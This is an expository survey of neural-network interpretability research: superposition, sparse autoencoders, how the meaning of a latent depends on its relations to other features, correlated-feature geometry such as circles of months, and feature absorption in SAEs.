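# Relationships between features in neural networks, and how they change what a single feature means

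## Features, superposition and three ways to say what a feature means

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer, often several thousand numbers long. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, usually by looking for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this line of code contains an error". Researchers give each feature a short label and use the labels to explain or change the network's behaviour.

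Features occur together in the data, share space inside the network and affect one another. Most labels describe a feature in isolation, so any of these relationships can make a sensible label incomplete or wrong.

### Features as directions

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. Much of the field works from the view that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, as set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

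Which properties count as features is harder to decide. Elhage and colleagues considered any function of the input, but that would include mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered any property that people can understand, but that would exclude chemistry that a protein-folding network uses and nobody has yet described. They loosely settled on any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

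A neuron is one of the numbers in the list, at a layer where the network's arithmetic treats each number separately. Sometimes a feature has its own neuron, but often it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

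Some of this mixing is harmless. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two features can lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features do not overlap, and a rotation can separate them. In superposition, by contrast, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can separate them all.

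### Superposition, with three directions in a plane

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more than n features if their directions overlap somewhat. This overlap causes interference, which means that a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

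Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Put three features, A, B and C, in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, so if a, b and c are the strengths of the three features,

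reading of A = a − ½b − ½c

and likewise for B and C. A function called a ReLU then replaces any negative reading with zero.

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the decoder recovers it exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. When two are active, the decoder recovers each at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

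So the arrangement is worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two are rarely present at once. Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in networks they trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The tradeoff also changes when features tend to occur together, because interference between them is no longer rare.

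### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for estimating them. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first out of a few parts at a time. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of a very large number of units:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Its decoder adds up one direction per unit, weighted by those strengths, to give a reconstruction x̂:

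x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

The weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ decide when unit i fires, and dᵢ is the direction it adds when it does. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction loss. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The sum includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, with no gain in sparsity. The average number of units active at once is called L0.

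In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million units. All three had an L0 below 300, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one of the network's sublayers from that sublayer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that because a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, an analyst can use it to trace connections through the sublayer, whereas an SAE only redescribes the activations at one point.

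Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call the units of an SAE "features", but a growing number of researchers call them "latents". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use "feature" for the concept the network works with and "latent" for the learned direction that may encode it. The distinction is useful because a latent is an analyst's estimate, which can be wrong. In the 34-million-unit SAE, roughly 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. One feature can also be spread over several latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders and found that many of the latents active in late layers closely matched single neurons, while the other latents varied more from one training run to the next. A latent that a second run would not have produced is weak evidence that the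 network has a matching feature.

### Why researchers want to read features one at a time

Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if we can describe it using features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. They consider this the most important property because it allows people to reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of the space of possible activations grows exponentially with its dimension, and they see no way to search or list such a space unless it breaks into parts that can be understood separately.

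Labelling 34 million latents independently takes 34 million labels, which an automated labeller can produce. The same latents form about 560 trillion pairs. If every label came with conditions about every other latent, nobody could read the result, however accurate it was. With independent labels and a low L0, a reader can take in what is active on a token as a list of a few hundred short descriptions. The ideal in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is therefore one concept for each latent, one latent for each concept, and few latents active on any one input. An analyst could then watch for a single latent as a warning sign, or adjust it and expect a predictable change.

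Some latents come close to this ideal. Templeton and colleagues found one that fires on mentions, descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though they had trained the SAE only on text.

Bolik and colleagues reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the phrase "yellow shovel" should activate the same latents as "shovel", plus some for "yellow". Wide SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data. But on a real language model, putting adjectives before a noun also switched off latents that had been active for the noun alone.

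### Three readings of a latent

Evidence for a latent's label can come from three sources. The first is the inputs on which the latent fires. The analyst collects the texts that activate it most and asks a person, or more often another language model, what they have in common. The second is the direction the latent writes, dᵢ. The network's final step turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and applying that step to dᵢ alone gives the tokens that the direction promotes. The third is intervention, which means altering the latent while the network runs and observing how the output changes. Ablation sets the latent's strength to zero. Steering pushes it up or down, usually by adding a multiple of dᵢ to the activation.

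These can disagree. Suppose a latent fires on quantities in ingredient lists, such as "200 g flour". Its inputs suggest the label "amounts in recipes", but its direction raises the scores of "oven", "bake" and "preheat", which suggests "baking". If we ablated the latent halfway through a bread recipe, "oven" would stay as likely as before, because a dozen other latents active on the recipe promote the same word. But the model would give the next measurement in cups, because a later layer uses this direction to choose between systems of units. The ablation therefore suggests the label "metric". Each label fits the evidence behind it, but someone who ablated this latent to stop the model writing about baking would fail.

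Real latents behave like this often enough to matter. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) report a latent that fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared labels from all three sources across several models. Labels based on inputs better predicted when a latent would fire, while labels based on the direction or on steering better predicted its effect on the output, often by a wide margin. Combined labels usually did best on both tests.

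*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that the same latent seldom both tracks input tokens and promotes output tokens. In Google's Gemma 2 models, latents in early layers mostly track input tokens, and those in late layers mostly promote output tokens. One early latent fires on the word "primary". Steering it hard makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text.

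A strong statistical link with a behaviour is no more reliable as a guide. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. They chose this example after the fact, but the overall results were similar. Across four models, when an ablation had an effect, predictions based on these associations got its direction right in only 17–35% of cases.

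A feature's effect also depends on how strongly it is steered. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in a small Qwen model that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate it most. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering the latent upward made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, and steering it further made the disclaimers disappear, although the label suggests they should increase.

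This holds even for a well-trained SAE. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can write the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and write perpendicular directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that a description that predicts when a latent fires is evidence of an association, while a claim about what the latent causes needs support from an intervention.

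### Four relations between features

Two features are correlated when they are active together more often or less often than they would be by chance. Correlation is a property of the data, so the network may still store correlated features in perpendicular directions.

Two feature directions overlap when their dot product is not zero, and overlapping features interfere whenever both are active. If they are never active together, the overlap may do no harm.

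One feature can also drive or suppress another. When a latent in an early layer writes a direction that a later latent's encoder responds to, the early latent's activity raises or lowers the later one's. Attribution graphs map these links for a single prompt.

Non-additive interaction concerns joint effects. Let f be some output of the network, such as the score of one token, and measure it with two features present, with each present alone and with neither. The interaction is

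f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

A result of zero means that the two effects add up. A positive result means that together they raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative result means they raise it by less. In machine learning on tables of data, "feature interaction" refers to the same idea applied to input variables (the table's columns). The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* describes a model that prices a big house in a good location at 400,000, a small one there at 200,000, a big one in a bad location at 250,000 and a small one there at 150,000. The interaction between size and location is 400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000.

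The calculation is the same for latents, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) defines the quantity relative to whatever else is present, so two latents may interact on one prompt and simply add up on another. Latents can interact even though the SAE's decoder only adds directions together, because, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out, the layers that follow can make effects reinforce or suppress one another.

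The three directions in the plane give an example if f is the reading of A after the ReLU. Then f is ½ when A and B are both active, 1 when only A is active, and 0 when only B or neither is active, which gives an interaction of −½. Without the ReLU, f would be −½ when only B is active, and the interaction would be zero. The overlap between the directions is the same in both cases, but the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects only with the ReLU.

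## December and Christmas: correlated words in a small network

Overlapping directions cause little interference when features rarely occur together. In text, many features often occur together, and a network can arrange their directions to use these correlations.

### Correlated features in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with small autoencoders, networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. They made correlated features by switching a whole group on and off together, and anti-correlated features by letting only one member of a group be active at a time.

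Given two anti-correlated pairs of features and two dimensions, the network put the features in each pair in opposite directions. When one feature is active, it produces a negative value for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the arrangement loses no information.

With two correlated pairs, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, so that only features from different pairs overlapped. Three correlated pairs would not fit that way, so the network placed the members of each pair side by side. A larger network, with two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, placed the features within each group almost perpendicular to one another.

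Correlated pairs could also merge. When the features were active more often, the network stored only (a + b)/√2 instead of a and b separately. This is the pair's principal component, the direction along which the two values vary most. The network dropped the difference, (a − b)/√2, so the merged direction tracks how much of the pair is present but not which member. None of three pairs merged when they were active less than about 5% of the time, and all three merged when they were active 25–50% of the time.

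Even so, the 2022 paper mostly treats interference as noise. Its networks keep overlaps small where possible and use the ReLU with a slightly negative constant to cut off the weak readings that remain.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this account is incomplete for realistic data. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They discarded words like "the" and "of" and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used about 1.62 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation.

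The network compresses each sample into m numbers, with m between 200 and 1,000 in most of the experiments, and then rebuilds it. Each feature is the presence of one word, so the features are known in advance. They don't have to be estimated with an SAE, so SAE errors cannot affect the result.

Let sᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be its direction. The network reads each word along the same direction it writes, so its estimate of sᵢ is

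ŝᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² sᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) sⱼ + bᵢ )

The term ‖wᵢ‖² sᵢ is the signal from the word itself, the sum is the interference from all the other words present, and bᵢ is a constant that the network learns. On the older account, ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1, so the signal is enough on its own and the network needs to filter out the interference. But only the total has to be accurate. If the words that overlap with word i tend to be present when word i is, their contributions push ŝᵢ towards 1 when it should be 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

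### Two words in one dimension

Suppose a network has a single dimension for "December" and "Christmas". It could merge them, as the 2022 networks did, by storing (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Reading either word back multiplies this number by 1/√2 again, so both words read as (s₁ + s₂)/2. Or it could store them in opposite directions, as s₁ − s₂, and use a ReLU to read them. With no constants, the readings of "December" and "Christmas" are:

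| Words present | Merged | Opposite, with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "December" only | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| "Christmas" only | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The merged version is exactly right when both words are present, but half of the reading for "Christmas" then comes from "December". Ablating "December" in such a text would lower the reading for "Christmas" from 1 to ½, although the word is still there. A text about a battle in December would also produce a reading of ½ for "Christmas", even without mentioning Christmas.

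The better version depends on how often the words appear together. Let p be the chance that both are present and q the chance that only "December" is, and assume that "Christmas" alone is equally likely. The average squared error is q for the merged version and 2p for the opposite one. Merging therefore gives the smaller error when q is less than 2p, which means that more than a third of the texts containing "December" also contain "Christmas".

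Merging also needs smaller weights. The squared weights add up to ½ + ½ = 1 in the merged version and 1 + 1 = 2 in the opposite one. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises this sum. Prieto and colleagues show that the gap grows with the number of words. To filter out interference, each word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words stored. Keeping only the top m principal components of the data reduces the sum to m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 instead of 10,000. Weight decay and a tight bottleneck therefore both favour solutions in which words help to rebuild each other.

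How well such a solution works depends on the data. If the samples varied along only m directions, the interference would supply exactly the part of each value that the signal lacked, and a network without a ReLU could rebuild everything. Text comes close enough to this for the method to be useful, but some error remains, and the ReLU can still help. In the example, adding a constant of −½ to the "Christmas" output would remove the false reading when only "December" is present. But "Christmas" would then read as ½ when both words are present and as 0 when it appears alone.

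### What the trained network did

The trained network showed the same tradeoff. Given "Christmas" alone, it reconstructed the word at a strength of only 0.2. In ordinary text, "December", "day" and other related words raised that value closer to 1, and interference improved the estimate in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, as in a calendar, their contributions almost cancel, so the network does not falsely output "Christmas".

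Rarer words depended on their context even more. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had readings near zero on their own, but the network recovered more than half of the variance in each of these words on the validation texts. Words such as "barometric" helped the network rebuild "mbar", a unit of pressure, in every validation sample where it occurred, and the network could not rebuild it in an unfamiliar context.

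This is a non-additive interaction in the sense of the formula in the previous section. "Beatles" and its usual context together produce a strong output, but the word without that context produces almost none, and when the context appears without the word, the ReLU and a negative constant suppress the output. A label such as "the word Beatles" would correctly describe when the output is high on Wikipedia text, but it would wrongly suggest that the word is sufficient.

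Words that occur in the same texts also ended up with similar directions. In the 200-dimensional network, a map of the directions showed separate clusters for verbs, proper names and sports, and the cluster for science had smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Even words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance formed clusters. A word's direction can therefore be close to those of medical terms because the network has picked up the topic, even if the network keeps little information about that particular word.

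Some words relied on interference more than others. In an 800-dimensional network, using a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words that a decoder without a ReLU could recover, all of them among the most frequent. Another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Interference also helps words outside the 522, such as "Beatles", which gains from both its context and the ReLU.

### A circle of months

In the Wikipedia samples, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the two main principal components of the months are a cosine and a sine, each with a period of one year. Plotting the months against these components gives a circle.

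In the ideal case of twelve months in two dimensions, the dot product of two months' directions is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the constants, January contributes 0.17 to its own reading, December and February add 0.14 each, and July subtracts 0.17. January's reading is therefore 0.17 when it is the only month present and 0.46 when December and February are present too. If all twelve months are present, the contributions sum to zero.

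The trained network had 1,000 dimensions, and its vectors for the months formed a circle. No two of these vectors were perpendicular, but a decoder without a ReLU still recovered 98% of the months' variance.

To see when a network learns this arrangement, Prieto and colleagues made an artificial dataset of twelve features with the same cyclic correlations and varied the width of the bottleneck. An autoencoder without a ReLU learned the principal components at every width. One with a ReLU also learned them below six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it put the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU set the negative readings to zero. At twelve, it gave each feature its own axis. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as opposite pairs, with one pair on each axis.

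The correlations in the data were the same throughout. An analyst would find no circle in the eight-dimensional network alone, and might conclude from the twelve-dimensional network alone that the features were unrelated. The change also comes at different widths for different words. In the Wikipedia networks, the months became nearly perpendicular at widths where the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

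### Circles and maps without correlation

Some networks learn circles from data without such correlations, as in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding ones. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, and its position relative to other features depends on correlations and on the room available. A value-coding feature holds a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that can be read along a direction. If a network stores the sine and cosine of each hour, the hours lie on a circle whether or not they ever occur together.

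They trained one network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, and another to classify the direction from one American city to another as one of eight compass points. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so there were no correlations to learn from. In the city network, a linear readout fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, so the network had in effect learned a map of the cities.

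Ablations showed that both networks used these values. Keeping only the coordinate directions in each city's representation lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22.4%. For addition, the equivalent ablations lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.0% and 3.1%, respectively.

The distinction also affects steering. Increasing a feature that codes for presence should make the thing it stands for count as more strongly present. But if a feature codes for the cosine of an angle, doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the angle, and doubling it again gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. This works well in their experiments, but in ordinary text both explanations may apply to the same shape.

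### Agreement between separately trained networks

If correlations determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at similar arrangements when the data are correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress the input through a bottleneck and then identify the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks on each kind of data, listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each network, and measured how closely the lists matched.

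| Correlation between inputs | Agreement, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Agreement, 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| all classes linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Without correlations, chance in training largely determines which classes interfere. An analyst should not conclude much from an overlap between two features in such a network, since another such network is likely to overlap different features.

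The arrangement also determines which small changes to an input will fool the network. The most efficient way to push it from class 1 towards class 2 is to change the evidence for each class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w₂ − w₁). Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the product for class 3 is zero, so the evidence for class 3 doesn't change. If w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, the product is −√2, so that evidence falls sharply. The input represents evidence for class 3 in both networks, but it affects the choice between classes 1 and 2 only in the second.

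Attacks therefore carried over between networks with similar arrangements. When the training data had cyclic correlations, an attack built for one network fooled a second network 98% of the time. The rate was 33% with paired correlations and 5% with none. When the bottleneck was as wide as the number of classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. In a classifier with ten classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck before the last layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the two it was aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. In one case, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse. With a ten-dimensional bottleneck, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough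 to make a network vulnerable, but that attacks can have other causes.

Correlated words such as December and Christmas often shared directions in the autoencoders, but in the classifiers, features that were active in pairs ended up perpendicular. The different tasks probably explain this. A classifier that merged two classes would lose the difference between them, which it needs to choose the right one when both are present. An autoencoder that merges two words loses little information if they usually appear together. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of the features and on what the network is trained to do.

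### Groups of features in the weights

Pairwise overlaps only partly describe an arrangement of many features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find whole groups of features. It distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where features share space because of how they are related.

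Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. If W is the matrix whose columns are these five directions, then F = WWᵀ stretches every direction in the plane by 3/2, because three features share two dimensions, and every direction along the axis by 2, because two features share one. The directions that F stretches by the same factor form an eigenspace, and features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. Renumbering the features leaves F unchanged, so the groups can be found without knowing which features belong together.

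The method works cleanly when every feature lies in a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the features use up all the available dimensions, by a measure of each feature's share that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The three hand signs each have a share of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ and the two sides of the coin each have ½, so the shares add up to exactly 3. In 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features each, the total came very close to the number of dimensions, although at high sparsity a few features spread across several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have not checked whether language models meet this condition.

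The method finds the groups but does not show why they formed. Elhage and colleagues' networks also arranged unrelated features in triangles, which have the same eigenvalues as the rock, paper and scissors group. Telling whether the interference is incidental or structural still requires evidence from the data.

The method is also least informative where constructive interference is purest. If an autoencoder keeps exactly the m main principal components, F is the identity matrix, which stretches every direction by 1. All the features then fall into one eigenspace, so the method groups "December" no more closely with "Christmas" than with "chemistry". The link between "December" and "Christmas" still appears in their dot product, so comparing features in pairs gives more information in this case.

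### From small autoencoders to language models

A bag of words has no word order, and rebuilding one differs from predicting the next word. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it again developed clusters and a circle of months. But its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to rebuilding a bag of words.

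Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that how often the names of two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. They proved that embeddings trained on such data arrange the months in a circle, and derived the circle's shape from how often the names appear together. Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, had a similar circle in its activations when given sentences like "The month of the year is January".

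They then set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The information came from other seasonal words, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August. Adding ten such words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. So the positions of two features can reflect a relation that does not depend on how often those two occur together. Checking the correlation of one pair at a time, as in the December and Christmas example, could miss that relation.

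A language model can also use context to tell the month "May" from the verb, whereas an embedding has one vector for both. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that "may" occurs about six times as often as other months in a smaller Wikipedia corpus. Keeping only the 16% of uses that looked like the month raised the cosine similarity between predicted and learned month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how this happens.

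A matching shape also leaves open what the model does with it. Karkada and colleagues found that American states that are close together are mentioned together more often, and that this produces map-like patterns in both embeddings and Gemma. Prieto and colleagues' city network learned a map because it needed coordinates. A language model might form a map for either reason or both, and the test of comparing shapes with co-occurrence cannot separate them. Ablation could show whether the model uses the coordinates, as it did for the city network. (A later section, on counting characters, looks at a curve inside a language model in this way.)

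The autoencoders write and read each word along the same direction, so wᵢ · wⱼ gives the effect of either word on the reading of the other. A language model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's write and read directions can be almost perpendicular, although they have to be closely aligned if both have lengths near 1. The effect of "December" on the reading of "Christmas" is then the dot product of the direction that writes "December" and the direction that reads "Christmas". This effect could be large even if the two words' SAE decoder directions are perpendicular.

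## "Starts with S" and "short": when a specific latent takes over a general one

An SAE's sparsity penalty can distort its estimate of a language model's features when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is, but not the other way round. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. In feature absorption, which often occurs in SAEs, the parent's latent does not activate for some of its children, and those children's own latents add the parent's direction to the reconstruction instead.

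### A latent that misses one word

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied spelling because it is easy to check whether a word starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with, for example, "dog has the first letter:". They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at "dog" and thousands of other words. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations best separates one group, such as words starting with S, from all others. Finally, they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, for the latents that best matched each probe.

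In one SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the best match for "starts with S" was latent 6510. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of tokens the latent fires on that start with S) with recall (the share of tokens starting with S that the latent fires on). A person reading the texts that activate this latent would label it "starts with S".

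But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

To see which latents the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues ablated each one at the token "short" and measured the change in the score of "S" relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 changed this relative score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well below 0.5. To test whether the model needed latent 1085 for something else about the word, they removed the component along the probe's S direction from the latent and ablated what was left. This had no significant effect, so the original effect came from the S component.

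On "short", latent 1085 adds about as much along the S direction as latent 6510 does on the words it detects. The amount a latent adds is its activation strength times the cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's. Latent 1085's similarity is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. An analyst who looked only at the directions might dismiss latent 1085's overlap with the probe as interference.

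### Why training prefers absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If we ignore everything else the model represents, the activation is s for "sun" and s + h for "short". An SAE with two latents could use s for the first and h for the second, or it could use s for the first and the merged direction (s + h)/√2, which also has length 1, for the second.

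| Token | Separate: strengths | Separate: penalty | Merged: strengths | Merged: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild both activations exactly, since √2 · (s + h)/√2 = s + h. Their reconstruction loss is therefore zero, and they differ only in the sparsity penalty. The merged version's total loss is lower by 0.59λ whenever "short" appears and the same on other words, so training favors it for any positive λ.

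In the merged version, the encoder must switch the first latent off for "short". The encoder weights s − h do this, because their dot product is 1 with s and 0 with s + h. The first latent's output therefore represents "starts with S", even though the latent activates only when the word starts with S and is not "short".

Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the second latent writes h + δs, with δ between 0 and 1, and the first fires on "short" at strength 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty from the first section, which counts the length of each direction, is

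(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty keeps falling from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a penalty that ignores the length of the directions, which falls from 2 to 1.

Many newer SAEs have no such penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule favours absorption too. "Short" takes up two of the k places in the separate version but only one in the merged version, which leaves a place free for something else.

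### A toy experiment with four features

Chanin and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data with four features in perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. Then they made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, kept feature 1's overall rate at 5%, and trained the SAE again.

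| Latent | When the encoder makes it fire | What the decoder writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 | feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | feature 3 | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 | feature 2 |

The two independent features were unaffected. Latents 0 and 1 reproduced the pattern of "starts with S" and "short", even though the SAE had enough latents to represent every feature separately.

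Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. A merged latent writes parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it cannot match both when their proportion changes, and the parent latent makes up some of the difference. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of feature 0, its latent fired at 1.00 if feature 0 was alone and at 0.22 if both features were present at strength 1. The latent for feature 0 did not fire at all if feature 0 fell to 0.75 while feature 1 stayed at 1.

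Strongly correlated features can also partly absorb each other even when neither implies the other. When feature 1 occurred with feature 0 in 95% of cases and alone in the other 5%, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

Absorption needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, so one remedy is to force them to be the same. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post on these toy models, reports that this seemed to work in the first toy experiments, but that SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to have absorption or something similar.

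### Splitting without absorption

Bricken and colleagues had already described feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a single, more general latent in a small one. For example, a "mathematics" latent might split into "algebra" and "geometry" latents. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 fires on those starting with a capital "L".

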